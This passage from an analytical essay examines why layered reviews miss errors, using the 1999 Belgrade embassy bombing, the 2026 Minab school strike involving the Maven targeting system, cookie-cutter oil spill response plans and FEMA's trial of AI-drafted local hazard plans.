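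The loss would also appear too slowly for a two-week exercise to detect. Suppose a headquarters has ten senior planners and twenty juniors who do the groundwork, and it cuts the juniors. In the first year the same ten seniors check the drafts, so the review is as good as before unless the juniors had been catching errors. If the two longest-serving planners leave each year, all ten will have been replaced after five years. If other headquarters have made the same cut, fewer and fewer of the replacements will have built a plan by hand.

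As a compromise, Richards and Arrington propose shrinking the part of a headquarters that produces information while largely keeping the people who coordinate it and answer for it. They also want some spare people, because a very small staff could fail if it lost a section chief in a crisis. Their plan keeps the current experts but does less to train their successors, because staff have usually learned to judge information by producing it. They suggest trying new designs in one headquarters first. That trial should count the errors each staff misses as well as measure speed, because the smaller staff would probably do better on speed alone.

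A smaller staff could still set aside time for practice. Hochfellner (2026), in *Operational Art In The Digital Age*, recommends simulated planning exercises with compulsory pauses for reflection. The Fort Polk captains want staffs to rehearse without AI in case the enemy cuts their connection, which would also maintain their skills. A staff that wrote every fifth order without AI would lose about a fifth of the time that AI saves it. Nobody has tested whether that is enough practice to keep people good at checking the four that AI drafts.

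## Target lists: Belgrade in 1999 and Minab in 2026

Experienced reviewers can pass a bad plan if the records they check it against are wrong. On 7 May 1999 an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which American planners believed was a Yugoslav military office. On 28 February 2026 a missile hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and American investigators have reportedly concluded that the missile was American and aimed at a naval base. Several groups had reviewed each target. Only the 2026 planners had an AI tool, the Maven Smart System, but both sets of planners relied on out-of-date databases even though someone in the US government had more accurate information.

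### How a building becomes a target

In *Inadvertent Bombing of the Chinese Embassy in Belgrade, Yugoslavia, May 7, 1999* (Hamre, 1999), the deputy secretary of defense described to Congress how the United States selects and attacks targets. The president and senior advisers decide how to fight and what to spare. Staff in Washington or at a field headquarters then propose individual targets and build a folder on each, covering what it is, where it is and why it matters. Senior officers or civilians approve the folder, and a crew carries out the attack.

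Intelligence staff vet a target's location and current use before the target folder goes up for approval. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, current American doctrine makes this vetting optional. A former senior intelligence official told the newspaper it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting before the first day of a new campaign.

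Staff also compare the location with a no-strike list of hospitals, schools, embassies and places of worship, and estimate the harm an attack would do to people nearby. Military lawyers review the target list too. Human Rights Watch (2026) points out that the law of war requires an attacker to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and to call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not. But a lawyer normally has to judge the target as the folder describes it. If the folder wrongly identifies a building as a naval headquarters, the lawyer may still conclude, correctly, that attacking a naval headquarters is lawful.

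According to Hamre, the approving officers in 1999 asked whether the target was legitimate, what losing it would do to the enemy, and whether attacking at a different hour or from a different direction would spare civilians. They did not normally ask whether the target was actually at the given location, so all the later checks depended on somebody having vetted the location properly.

### How the CIA found the wrong building

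In March 1999, as NATO began bombing Yugoslavia over its repression in Kosovo, CIA officers started to consider an attack on the Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement, an agency that served the Yugoslav military. They had its street address, 2 Bulevar Umetnosti in New Belgrade, but guided bombs need exact coordinates, and none of the three maps the officers used showed the building.

*Pickering on Embassy Bombing* (Pickering 1999), the official American explanation to China, describes how an intelligence officer in Washington worked out the directorate's position from the known addresses of two hotels and a party headquarters about a mile to the east. The officer drew parallel lines from these landmarks to Bulevar Umetnosti and assumed that the house numbers there ran the same way as on the landmarks' street. They didn't, and the lines led to the Chinese embassy, about 300 metres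 from the directorate. Soldiers learn this technique to get a rough position in the field, but it is far too imprecise for picking out one office building in a city.

A correct record of the embassy's address would have exposed the mistake. The embassy had moved to New Belgrade in 1996, but the American databases still placed it about four miles away, in the old part of the city. American diplomats had visited the new building, its address was in the telephone book, and an American report from 1997 gave it correctly, but nobody had entered it in the databases. CIA director Tenet (1999) told Congress in *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* that the databases existed to catalogue targets, so embassies received little attention. He added that agencies saw maintaining the databases as unrewarding and often cut this work first when they were short of staff.

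The folder then went through several reviews:

| Review | What the reviewers examined | Why they missed the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Three meetings at the CIA | The proposal to attack the directorate | Nobody explained, or asked, how the officer had found the building |
| Database check at US European Command | Whether the folder's coordinates agreed with the database | An analyst at the mapping agency had already entered the wrong location |
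| Assessment of harm to civilians | Satellite images, and databases of protected sites | The images showed no flag or seal, and the databases had the embassy's old address |
| Review at the Pentagon | Military value, method of attack and risk to civilians | The reviewers took the location as settled |

Comparing the database of targets with the database of protected sites should have exposed errors in either one, but their compilers had not worked independently, and both listed the old address. Other intelligence agencies were also supposed to evaluate targets proposed in Washington, but by mistake nobody outside the Defense Department examined this one after European Command submitted it.

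Hamre believed that senior officers would have challenged the location if the folder had explained how the CIA had arrived at it. The folder's coordinates looked as exact as any others, just as the invented boundary names in the Fort Polk drafts looked real. A sentence about the method would have taken a minute to write and would have shown reviewers what to check. Hamre suggested that future folders describe the method used, with stricter standards for city offices than for oil refineries, which are easy to recognise from the air.

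### One officer's doubts

One intelligence officer came close to stopping the attack. He had no part in choosing targets and learned of the proposal by chance, but he remembered seeing a report a few years earlier that put the directorate a block away. On Tuesday 4 May he telephoned an officer at the task force in Naples and said he was trying to resolve the discrepancy. That evening he found information that supported his suspicion.

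He then left for two days of training without passing it on. According to Tenet, he did not yet know that the building was on the target list. He returned on Friday afternoon and learned that the attack was due that night. He couldn't reach his earlier contact, and by the time he got through to another officer in Naples, the bomber was on its way. The officers in Europe later recalled him saying that the building might not be the headquarters but still belonged to the directorate, which would have made it a legitimate target. A B-2 dropped five 2,000-pound bombs on the embassy, killing three Chinese journalists and injuring about 20 staff.

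This officer was the only independent check in the process, because his information came from neither the maps nor the database. But he could not put the target on hold while he looked into it. He could only telephone colleagues, who had to decide how seriously to take a stranger's half-confirmed memory. Representative Julian Dixon, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, said that even if the officer had succeeded, this would not have shown that the system worked.

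### Demand for targets, and China's disbelief

The official accounts make it hard to judge how much the demand for targets contributed. NATO struck about 900 targets in 78 days, or 11 to 12 a day. But the officer worked on the address in mid-April, about three weeks before the attack, which left plenty of time to telephone a diplomat who had served in Belgrade. Dixon contrasted this with the split-second choices of a pilot under fire, which he thought deserved more sympathy.

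Demand may help explain why the CIA proposed a target at all. According to The Independent, this was the only one the agency nominated during the war. It had no written procedure for nominating targets. Tenet refused to use time pressure or stretched resources as an excuse, but he told Congress that the intelligence agencies had for too long moved people from maintaining databases to supporting current operations. If so, demand for fast intelligence contributed to the error years before the war, when nobody recorded the embassy's move.

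China rejected the American explanation. Time's *How Spooks Botched Belgrade Bombing* reported that China would not accept the apology and wanted the people responsible punished. Many Chinese people believed the attack was deliberate. Pickering acknowledged that some early American statements had been confused and contradictory.

The suspicion is understandable, because all the detailed evidence for an accident comes from the government that dropped the bombs. But American officials admitted failures at every level of review, and the House committee checked their account by reading the original targeting documents and interviewing both the officer who had raised doubts and the officers he had telephoned. It concluded that those calls had been a simple miscommunication.

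### What outsiders can establish about Minab

Anyone with recent satellite images could have seen that the building in Minab was a school. It had once belonged to the neighbouring Revolutionary Guard navy base. According to Just Security, the building got its own fence between 2013 and 2016. It also lost its watchtowers and gained three entrances for the public, blue and pink walls, and the painted lines of a sports field on its asphalt. The school also had a website, as Reuters reported in *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*.

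The number of deaths is less certain. Airwars, a London group that tracks conflicts, estimates that between 157 and 168 people died and between 95 and 111 were injured. AP (2026) reports that the group identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger. Iranian authorities told The New York Times that at least 175 people had died. News outlets report different figures from Iranian state media. AP gives a total of 168, while CNN gives 168 children and 14 adults, or 182 in total.

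The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. The New York Times (2026) and The Intercept (2026) cited unnamed officials who said a preliminary military inquiry had found that American forces targeted the school because they mistook it for part of the base. In June President Trump said, "I don't think it was us." In July he conceded that old intelligence or a mistake might have been the cause, but suggested without evidence that images of American missile fragments at the site might be AI-generated.

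### How the school reportedly passed review

Most of what is known about the review comes from anonymous officials. Their accounts broadly agree, but reporters for different outlets may have interviewed the same few people.

According to a Los Angeles Times investigation summarised by The Decoder, an American intelligence analyst noticed in 2019 that the building had changed and recorded this in a digital tool. The tool had no link to the official database the military uses to develop targets, so the note never reached the commanders. An official told AP much the same. Staff reviewed the site several times afterwards without updating the entry. In a letter to the defense secretary, Kaine (2026), a Democratic senator, complained that reviewers kept revalidating the school as a military target.

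The official database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in changes. An automated replacement is years behind schedule, and Congress's auditors pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. To prepare the coordinates for Minab, Central Command's officers reportedly used Defense Intelligence Agency data that still labelled the building as part of the base.

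Staff cuts may have removed another chance to find the mistake. In late 2022, Congress ordered the Pentagon to create a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut sharply after taking office. Wes Bryant, who had worked there, told AP that this stopped the office's work on updating no-strike lists. An anonymous former Pentagon official called the bombing a natural result of such changes. That seems too strong, because Bryant also said it was well known that the list was out of date when he worked at the Pentagon, and the school had been separate from the base for at least eight years before the cuts.

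CNN reported in July that commanders had also received warnings. *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (Common Dreams and The New Arab, 2026) summarises CNN's account, in which three sources described repeated messages that the intelligence behind the target list was badly out of date and needed checking again. Senior commanders bypassed the messages and approved the strikes. A later CNN story, Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, adds that two of the sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war. It is unclear whether any message named the school, which matters because a general warning about thousands of old entries is easier to dismiss than a warning that one particular building now has a playground.

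### Maven and the first day

The attack on Iran began at a much faster pace than the one on Yugoslavia. The Decoder reports that the Maven Smart System suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, and cites a Wall Street Journal figure of more than 3,000 targets hit in the first days. A thousand suggestions in 24 hours would average one every 86 seconds.

Palantir, a data company, makes Maven, which brings satellite images, radar and other intelligence together on one screen, where staff can plan a strike by clicking and dragging. Maven can also suggest targets, help staff rank them and recommend weapons and fuel, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). Anthropic's language model Claude reads and summarises documents within the system.

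A target that Maven suggests is not necessarily new. Mark Cancian, a retired Marine officer, told Reuters that Central Command would have had a long-standing list of targets in case of war with Iran. *27 Years Later, Still Bombing the Wrong Targets*, an essay that compares Minab with Belgrade, suggests that Maven may have pulled some recommendations from a database of targets that people had already approved. This could reconcile Cancian's view with Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, which describes the school as an addition to an AI-generated list that lacked adequate human supervision. If so, reviewers on the first day were looking at a mistake that people had made earlier.

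In September, American media reported that Pentagon investigators had named excessive reliance on AI, faulty intelligence and old images as causes of the strike. 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of the reporting, cites US officials as saying that some Central Command staff had expected the Maven software to flag outdated or inconsistent information in the basic intelligence on a target. A Palantir spokesperson replied that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in intelligence.

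If both statements are accurate, nobody was doing the check. Staff assumed the information was current because Maven gave no warning, which is a form of automation bias. Maven could hardly have shown them the analyst's note if it wasn't connected to the tool that held it. It could have displayed the date of the last confirmed look at the building, if the database recorded one, and staff could have found out in a few minutes whether it did.

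A flag might not have been enough. If CNN's sources are right, commanders had already been warned that the intelligence was old and went ahead anyway. Another warning would have helped only if someone had been required to act on it before the strike.

### An investigation still unpublished

The Pentagon could settle several of these points by publishing its investigation. The general in charge reportedly gave an initial version to Central Command in April, and members of Congress called for its release in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In mid-October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that Hegseth's advisers had told staff not to expect publication before 3 November, although the Pentagon's report had been nearly finished for months. In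 1999, by contrast, Pickering explained the embassy bombing to China within six weeks.

The delay also affects the people still choosing targets. Cohen's sources said that Central Command had restricted the interviews with those involved to a handful of officers, though commanders still attacking Iran could have learned from them. They also said that by early July nobody had asked the Defense Intelligence Agency for the detailed assessment that normally follows a notable strike. A US official disputed the implication of neglect, telling CNN that an independent investigation was meant to replace that assessment and took longer because the failures went back years.

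### Whether the data or the pace was at fault

The case for blaming people and records is strong. Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, said that human analysts had missed the changes in the satellite images or had not entered what they knew into the database. They thought AI was unlikely to make such an error because an internet search would have turned up the school. Officials told The New York Times much the same in March, calling it "human error in wartime". The embassy bombing supports this view because staff made a very similar mistake using paper maps, with three weeks available.

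Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of Project Maven, the programme behind the system, criticises the people too. He told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had withered as a career field over two decades of counterterrorism, and that as early as 2017 he could barely find people to fill its jobs. Such a shortage limits how many old entries staff can recheck, whatever software they have.

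The argument that AI would have caught the error is weaker than it first appears, because it assumes a program with recent images, internet access and an instruction to look for schools. The Iran campaign's planners had one of the most advanced targeting systems in the world, and if the reports are right, it did not catch the error. Albergotti also explains that when reviewers notice something odd about a target, they can send it to software that compares images to look for changes. The software is least likely to check targets with outdated information, which most need it, because a reviewer who has only old information has no reason to request the comparison.

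Hamre told Congress that the embassy was the only case among some 900 targets in which planners had put a legitimate target in the wrong building. At that rate, 3,000 targets would include about three such mistakes even if the reviewers in 2026 were just as careful, and the campaign's pace would put them all within days. Minab alone is therefore no evidence that AI has made review worse.

Even Hamre's figure is probably too low. People would probably notice if an embassy or a school were bombed, but if planners mistook an empty warehouse for a barracks, the damage might look right from the air and nobody would count it as an error. One case is also too few to give a reliable rate.

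Accounts from Gaza describe a much hastier review. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine on Lavender, an Israeli program that marked people as suspected militants. Unnamed intelligence officers told Abraham that they had often spent about 20 seconds on each person before approving an attack, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. At that speed one reviewer could approve attacks on 180 people an hour, and the check would not catch cases where the program had confused one man with another. The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify militants. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts had to examine each target independently.

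At a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026, witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The embassy bombing supports their warning, though it did not involve AI. People at several levels approved the target, and none of them established what the building was.

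### Reviewers who share a database

Three independent checks that each caught 70% of errors would together miss about 3%, but three people who look up the same wrong entry can all miss the error every time. Pickering called the database review at European Command "a circular process" because it checked the CIA's location against an entry that repeated that location. The reviewers who kept revalidating the Minab target may have done something similar. Each approval would have made the entry look better established, even though nobody had learned anything new about the building.

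Reviewers can also all ask the same question when it is too narrow. In 1999 they asked whether any embassy stood near the directorate, but nobody asked what evidence showed that the targeted building was the directorate. Tenet said they were not looking for the Chinese embassy. A reviewer who first asked who worked in the building would have needed evidence from outside the folder.

In both cases that evidence was easy to get. Somebody could have looked in the Belgrade telephone book or asked a diplomat who had been to the embassy. For Minab, a recent photograph or an online search would have been enough. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that software could compare target lists with public services such as Google Maps and send any anomalies to a person. This looks like a good use of automation, because it draws on a source that the target database does not use. But a map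 may omit a school, and an enemy who knows about the check could label a barracks as a school. An anomaly should therefore lead to a closer look before anyone decides what the site is, and a clean result should not count as vetting.

Connecting the military's own databases would help too, since the 2019 note might then have reached the people choosing targets. But a merged system can copy one mistake everywhere, as happened with the embassy's old address. To prevent this, each entry needs to show where its information came from and when somebody last confirmed it. Reviewers could then see that five approvals based on the same old photograph amount to only one piece of evidence.

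Rechecking a long target list takes less work than the pace of the first day suggests. Suppose, purely for illustration, that checking a fixed target against a new image and public sources takes an hour. A thousand targets would then take 25 analysts one 40-hour week. Staff could not do this on the morning of an attack, but they could do it beforehand, especially when the attacker chooses the date and has kept the list for years. They could start with the oldest entries and with buildings in towns. They would have to check again for recent changes shortly before the strike, but by then they would know what each building should look like.

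The American remedies of 1999 were narrower. Officials promised to report every embassy that moved, to ask other governments where their buildings were, and to update critical databases faster. A foreign ministry will reliably give its embassy's address, but no one had the job of telling the Pentagon about a new primary school in Minab. The analyst who noticed the school had no more power to remove a target from the list than the officer who telephoned Naples. In his letter of 24 July, Kaine asked Hegseth what formal procedure analysts have for reporting concerns about a target, and what happens to the target after they do.

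## Emergency plans: oil spills and local hazard plans

The officers who reviewed the Belgrade and Minab targets checked them against inaccurate records. Before 2010, American officials often checked only that oil companies' spill plans contained the required sections. In 2009 the Minerals Management Service, which then regulated offshore drilling, approved BP's plan for oil spills in the Gulf of Mexico. On 20 April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded, killing 11 people, and oil poured from BP's well for 87 days.

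A contractor produced long, plausible plans cheaply without AI by reusing its own text, and the office that approved them had no routine for checking whether the text was true. American counties can now use AI to draft their own hazard plans, which also need a government office's approval.

### Five plans from one template

BP's oil spill plan, dated 30 June 2009, covered all the company's operations in the Gulf. The campaign group PEER found that the plan's list of sensitive wildlife in the Gulf included sea lions, seals, sea otters and walruses, and that the web address given for an equipment supplier was that of a Japanese home-shopping site. PEER guessed that somebody had copied the animals from a plan for the Arctic. The presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon spill found instead, in its final report, *Deep Water* (2011), that the plan's writers had copied about five pages from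 the websites of NOAA, the federal ocean agency, without any visible effort to find out what applied to the Gulf.

In June 2010 a House subcommittee questioned senior executives of BP, ExxonMobil, Chevron, ConocoPhillips and Shell about their spill plans. Its chairman, Edward Markey, said the plans had covers of different colours but 90% identical content, according to the hearing record, *Drilling Down on America's Energy Future* (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, 2013). Four of the five plans mentioned walruses. Three gave a telephone number for Peter Lutz, a marine scientist who had died in 2005 (Society of Environmental Journalists, *Lawmakers Attack Plans Oil Companies Had in Place*). *Opening Statement of Rep. Henry A. Waxman* (2010) adds that one firm, the Response Group, wrote all five, and calls them "cookie cutter" plans.

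Politicians at a televised hearing had a strong incentive to make oil companies look foolish, but even Joe Barton, a Republican who defended the companies' expertise, agreed that a 500-page cookie-cutter document was not an adequate response to a blowout.

The plans' claims about capacity mattered more than the mention of walruses, which did no harm in itself. BP said it could handle a spill of 250,000 barrels a day, about four times the rate at which its well leaked. Federal scientists later estimated that skimming boats had collected about 3% of the oil. BP and ExxonMobil both promised, in the same words, to "assemble a team of technical experts" if nobody could shut off a leak on the seabed. ExxonMobil's plan had 40 pages on dealing with the press, including 13 ready-made press releases, and nine pages on removing oil.

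All five companies relied on the same main contractor and the same 22,000 gallons of dispersant (a chemical that breaks up oil) stored in Kiln, Mississippi. Waxman treated this as more evidence that they were unprepared. That seems unfair, because large spills are rare and sharing equipment is sensible. But if a hurricane damaged two companies' wells at once, both would send for the same dispersant. A reviewer could find that problem only by reading the plans together and adding up the supplies they rely on.

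Shared text could even have made the reviewers' work easier. If Markey's figure was right, a reviewer with software that marked the differences could have read one 500-page plan in full and about 50 pages of each of the other four, or 700 pages instead of 2,500. A reviewer who found the mention of walruses in one plan could also have removed it from all four plans that contained it. But a sentence can be true of one company's wells and false of another's, so a reviewer who skips the shared text first has to check whether it should be shared.

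### What the regulator checked

In September 2010 an Interior Department panel, the OCS Safety Oversight Board, reported on how the agency reviewed these plans. Some of the agency's oil spill coordinators told the board that the procedure was designed to check whether the required sections were there, not whether the information in them was accurate. In the Gulf, they did not verify contact details or the calculation of the worst spill a company might have to deal with, even though that figure determines how much equipment the company needs.

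The board doubted that the Gulf reviewers were qualified to do more. People who might have helped seldom saw the plans. The Coast Guard, which would be in charge of carrying them out, often did not review them and received no notice when new ones came in. The Environmental Protection Agency had no part in the review. Inspectors did not confirm that contractors' equipment was available, or even present.

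Shortage of time seems an inadequate explanation, because the agency could have afforded enough reviewers, given the size of the industry it regulated. The Gulf office had about 170 plans to review every two years, and many ran to more than 500 pages. At 500 pages each, that is 85 plans and 42,500 pages a year. One full-time reader, at two minutes a page, could have read them all in about 1,400 hours. The board didn't say how many coordinators the office had, and they had other duties too. Checking the plans would have taken longer than reading them. If a specialist needed 60 hours to test the main claims in each plan (an invented figure), the Gulf would have needed about three specialists.

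Even a perfect reviewer would have approved a plan that could not stop the leak, because the rules did not require it to. The regulator's staff told the board that the plans were mainly about recovering oil from the surface. The formula for the worst case assumed that oil would flow for no more than 30 days. By the Joint Chiefs of Staff's standard for military plans, BP's plan could count as complete because the official list of tasks left out stopping the leak, which was the hardest task.

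### Why a full set of headings proves so little

A list of required sections is attractive to an approving office because it applies equally to every company, an official can defend it in court, and a new employee can apply it within a week. It also catches real faults, such as a plan with no arrangements for wildlife.

But the effort needed to satisfy such a list depends on how easily text can be produced. A company that has to write its own section on wildlife must ask somebody what lives in the Gulf, so the finished section is weak evidence that a biologist took part. Once a contractor can paste in five pages from a website, the reviewer still ticks the box for that section, but it shows only that the contractor knew the heading was required.

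A language model makes this easier for everyone, and it would probably do a better job than the Response Group did. A current model that wrote or edited a Gulf plan would be unlikely to leave in the walruses, and with web access it could test every link. That would remove the warning signs that are easiest to spot. A reader who found walruses in the BP plan had good reason to question what it said about the skimming boats, but a plan without such errors could overstate the boats' capacity just as badly.

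### Plans meant to reassure

The sociologist Lee Clarke had described such plans a decade before the spill. In *Mission Improbable* (1999), he examined plans for an oil spill in Alaska, for evacuating Long Island after a nuclear accident, and for protecting Americans in a nuclear war. He called them "fantasy documents". Clarke argued that organisations write them for dangers they have little experience of and cannot control, and that the plans serve mainly to persuade the public and regulators that somebody is in charge. Many of the planners believe what they write.

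If Clarke is right, telling reviewers to read more carefully won't achieve much. A regulator who found that nobody could clean up a large spill would have to stop the drilling, which neither the company nor the government wanted. Rex Tillerson, then head of ExxonMobil, came close to confirming this at the 2010 hearing. His company had said it was prepared for a worst case, but under questioning he conceded that the industry was not well equipped for a spill like BP's and focused on preventing one.

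Emergency planners reasonably reply that the document is the least important product of planning. Ronald Perry and Michael Lindell argued in *Preparedness for Emergency Response* (2003) that planning is a continuing process in which people learn who does what, train together and find out what they lack. A process that produces a dull or inaccurate document may still teach its participants a great deal. The Gulf plans also had some real content. The contractors they named sent boats and dispersant to the spill.

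This defence works only if the people who will respond take part in the planning. The five oil companies had bought much of their text from one firm, so a reader could not tell from the plan whether anyone at the company had done the planning that Perry and Lindell value. The same doubt applies to any plan drafted by AI.

Lack of experience doesn't fully explain the gap in the Gulf plans either. In 1979 the Ixtoc I well blew out in the Mexican part of the Gulf, in much shallower water, and took more than nine months to bring under control. A reviewer who knew about it could have asked BP what it would do after day 30.

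### What changed after the spill

The regulator acted first through notices to companies, which are quicker to issue than regulations. By November 2010 it was asking companies drilling in deep water to show they could obtain and use equipment to contain a leaking well. This filled the largest gap in the old requirements.

The Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), which took over plan reviews in 2011, wrote standard procedures for them and built these into its electronic permit system. It also set up a training and qualification scheme for the analysts who review the plans, according to the Interior Department Office of Inspector General (2018). In *Equipment Preparedness Verification*, BSEE describes regular visits to storage sites in the Gulf, California and Alaska, where its staff inspect the equipment listed in the plans and read its maintenance records. These visits provide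 an independent check that reviewers lacked in 2009.

The inspector general concluded in *BSEE Has Opportunities To Help Industry Improve Oil Spill Preparedness* (2018) that the bureau was meeting its responsibility to help the industry prepare for spills, but made eight recommendations. A follow-up, *The Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement Made Progress* (2022), found that the bureau had made progress on them.

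The regulation has hardly changed. Ten days after the hearing, Rep. Edward Markey introduced a bill to make companies update their plans (Markey's office, 2010). BSEE's *Regulatory Agenda* (2025) described the response-plan rules as last substantially updated 28 years earlier and listed a revision that the agency still intended to propose. A proposed rule on Arctic drilling, published in the Federal Register (2026) in August, would also affect the response-plan rules.

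Approvals are probably stricter than in 2009, since trained analysts now follow a procedure and look at equipment. It is hard to say how much stricter, because there seems to be no published count of plans the bureau has sent back for correction, before or after the spill, and no measurement of the share of errors its analysts catch.

### How a county's hazard plan wins approval

Most American counties have a hazard mitigation plan, which describes the floods, fires and storms the county can expect and lists projects to reduce the damage, such as raising houses or widening culverts. Counties don't use the plan to respond to a flood. They need it because the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) gives certain grants only to places with an approved plan. Those grant programmes allocated more than $3 billion in fiscal year 2023, according to FEMA's *Planning Assistant for Resilient Communities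 (PARC) Pilot Project*.

The county sends its draft to the state's hazard mitigation officer, who reviews it and passes it to one of FEMA's ten regional offices. Under federal rules, the regional office should finish its review within 45 days "whenever possible". If the plan meets the requirements, the county's elected leaders adopt it, and it remains valid for five years. FEMA has delegated approval to some states.

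Reviewers use a form based on the regulation. They check whether the county documented how it made the plan and who took part, and whether it invited the public and neighbouring communities to comment. The plan must cover the location, severity and history of each natural hazard, and what is vulnerable to it. It must also set priorities among the projects, with attention to costs and benefits, and name who will carry them out. The form has space to note the page where each item appears and mark it "met" or "not met". Every required item must be met.

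This resembles the review that passed BP's plan, though FEMA has tried to avoid its worst faults. Under its guidance, reviewers should consider a requirement's intent as well as literal compliance, and the form has room for comments on a plan's strengths and weaknesses. The first group of questions also concerns the planning process, which Perry and Lindell think matters most. But a reviewer in a regional office may never have seen the county, and is unlikely to notice if the plan places a flood on the wrong creek, an error the county's road engineer would spot at once. Many counties also take their risk figures from FEMA's own National Risk Index, so comparing those figures with the index is not an independent check.

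Ward Lyles, Philip Berke and Gavin Smith scored approved local plans in *A comparison of local hazard mitigation plan quality in six states, USA* (2014) and found that quality varied widely, so approval evidently guarantees little more than a minimum standard. Nobody appears to have measured what share of flaws the state and FEMA reviewers catch, or to have published how many reviewers there are, so one cannot work out how many hours each plan gets.

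AI is unlikely to overwhelm these reviewers with drafts, as it could a military staff. A county needs only one approved plan every five years, however quickly it can write one, so the number of plans cannot grow tenfold. It may grow a little if small towns that could never afford a consultant start applying, which would be good. Plans may also get longer, because extra pages cost the county nothing and might help satisfy a doubtful reviewer. A regional office could protect its reviewers' time by limiting plan length, which would cost less than hiring more reviewers.

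### The Homeland Security pilot of 2024

The Department of Homeland Security announced three trials of generative AI on 18 March 2024, according to NACo's *Department of Homeland Security unveils new Artificial Intelligence Roadmap* (2024). In FEMA's trial, the Planning Assistant for Resilient Communities (PARC), communities in two FEMA regions used a language model to help draft their hazard plans. One region covers New York, New Jersey and the American Caribbean, and the other covers Texas and four nearby states. FEMA chose these regions because their communities were diverse and had reached different stages of planning.

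The model drew on public FEMA documents, existing hazard plans, and data on each community's population and environment. Participants took online training in how to write prompts and what the tools could not do. FEMA hoped faster drafting would leave communities more time to consult the public and choose projects. The agency promised "rigorous data checks" and human involvement to keep the output accurate, but it did not specify who would check a draft, against what, or for how long.

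A model that learns from FEMA's guidance and from earlier plans will be good at writing what FEMA's form requires. That keeps a county from losing a grant over a missing paragraph, but it also weakens the form as a test, because the drafter and the reviewer are working from the same list. FEMA did not discuss this problem. A model given enough material could even write a convincing account of public meetings that hardly anyone attended. A reviewer would learn more about whether the county really planned from an attendance list and a call to two of the people on it.

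The department announced in October 2024 that all three trials had succeeded. FEMA's main finding, quoted in FedScoop's *DHS touts AI work and pilots a year after executive order*, was that improving users' understanding of AI and getting feedback from communities is "an important first step". FedScoop judged that FEMA was still at a preliminary stage, while MeriTalk (2024) described the work as a completed first phase. The announcements did not include how many plans the communities drafted, how many errors they found, how much time they saved, or whether FEMA's reviewers approved the results.

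There is little evidence of what happened next. In August 2025 FEMA asked for permission to keep collecting state, local and tribal plans, with no big changes expected, according to PRIA's summary, *FEMA Seeks OK to Collect State Hazard Mitigation Plans* (2025). So the review seems to be continuing much as before, whether or not AI helped write the plans.

Two other projects may turn out to be useful, but their own descriptions don't include a test of how well people check an AI's draft either. StateScoop's *Aspen Digital initiative aims to bring practical AI tools to emergency management* reports that Aspen Digital, a programme of the Aspen Institute, is looking for existing AI tools that could help emergency managers with disaster planning and other jobs. The federal standards agency NIST aimed to produce at least three methods by 2026 for analysing texts on resilience planning, with people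 involved at critical stages. Emergency managers are surely drafting plans with ordinary chatbots as well, and nobody seems to be counting the errors in those plans.

FEMA could fill much of this gap at modest cost. It could take 20 plans drafted with AI and 20 without, remove any sign of which is which, and have its usual reviewers assess them. Then it could send an engineer to each county for a day to check ten of the plan's statements on site. The visits would take 40 days of an engineer's time, plus travel. The comparison would show whether AI drafts contain more errors, and whether reviewers who work only from the document notice them.

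### Whether drills test a plan better than reading does

The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, a presidential commission, warned that methods that worked in the Gulf could not simply be transferred to the icy seas of the Arctic. Some drilling sites there were about 1,000 miles from the nearest Coast Guard base. The commission advised the Interior Department to make sure companies had satisfactorily demonstrated their capabilities in the Arctic, and not only described them, before the department decided that drilling there was appropriate.

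For example, in February 2012 the department approved Shell's spill plan for the Chukchi Sea, off Alaska. Shell's preparations included a steel dome to lower over a leaking well. That September the dome was wrecked during a test in calm water in Puget Sound, and Shell could not drill into oil-bearing rock that year. An electrical fault had reportedly opened a valve. Reviewers could not have found that fault by reading the plan.

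Smaller drills reveal smaller problems of the same kind. POGO's *Oil Spill Response Exercises Exposed Serious Vulnerabilities* describes an unannounced exercise in which BSEE had a company put its equipment in the water. When the crew arrived by boat, they found the water shallower than expected, which affected the use of equipment listed in the company's plan. A reader with a good chart might have caught this, but only if they had thought to check the depth at that spot.

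A bad plan can still pass a drill. POGO, a watchdog group, complains that BSEE's account of the exercise was vague, and highlights its remark that "over-coaching" had sometimes occurred. If that means consultants or officials prompted the participants, the exercise tested the people prompting rather than the participants. The organisers also choose the scenario, so a company whose plan assumes a surface leak will probably rehearse one. The offshore rules require companies to exercise their whole plan at least once every three years but let them do it in parts. A company can therefore rehearse its telephone calls and its boats months apart without learning whether the calls would get the boats sent out.

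A drill can also identify problems that officials then don't fix. In July 2004, about 300 officials met in Louisiana for five days to plan how they would respond if a hurricane flooded New Orleans. They foresaw much of what happened when Hurricane Katrina arrived 13 months later. A House committee found in *A Failure of Initiative* (2006) that the authorities had only partly acted on the lessons.

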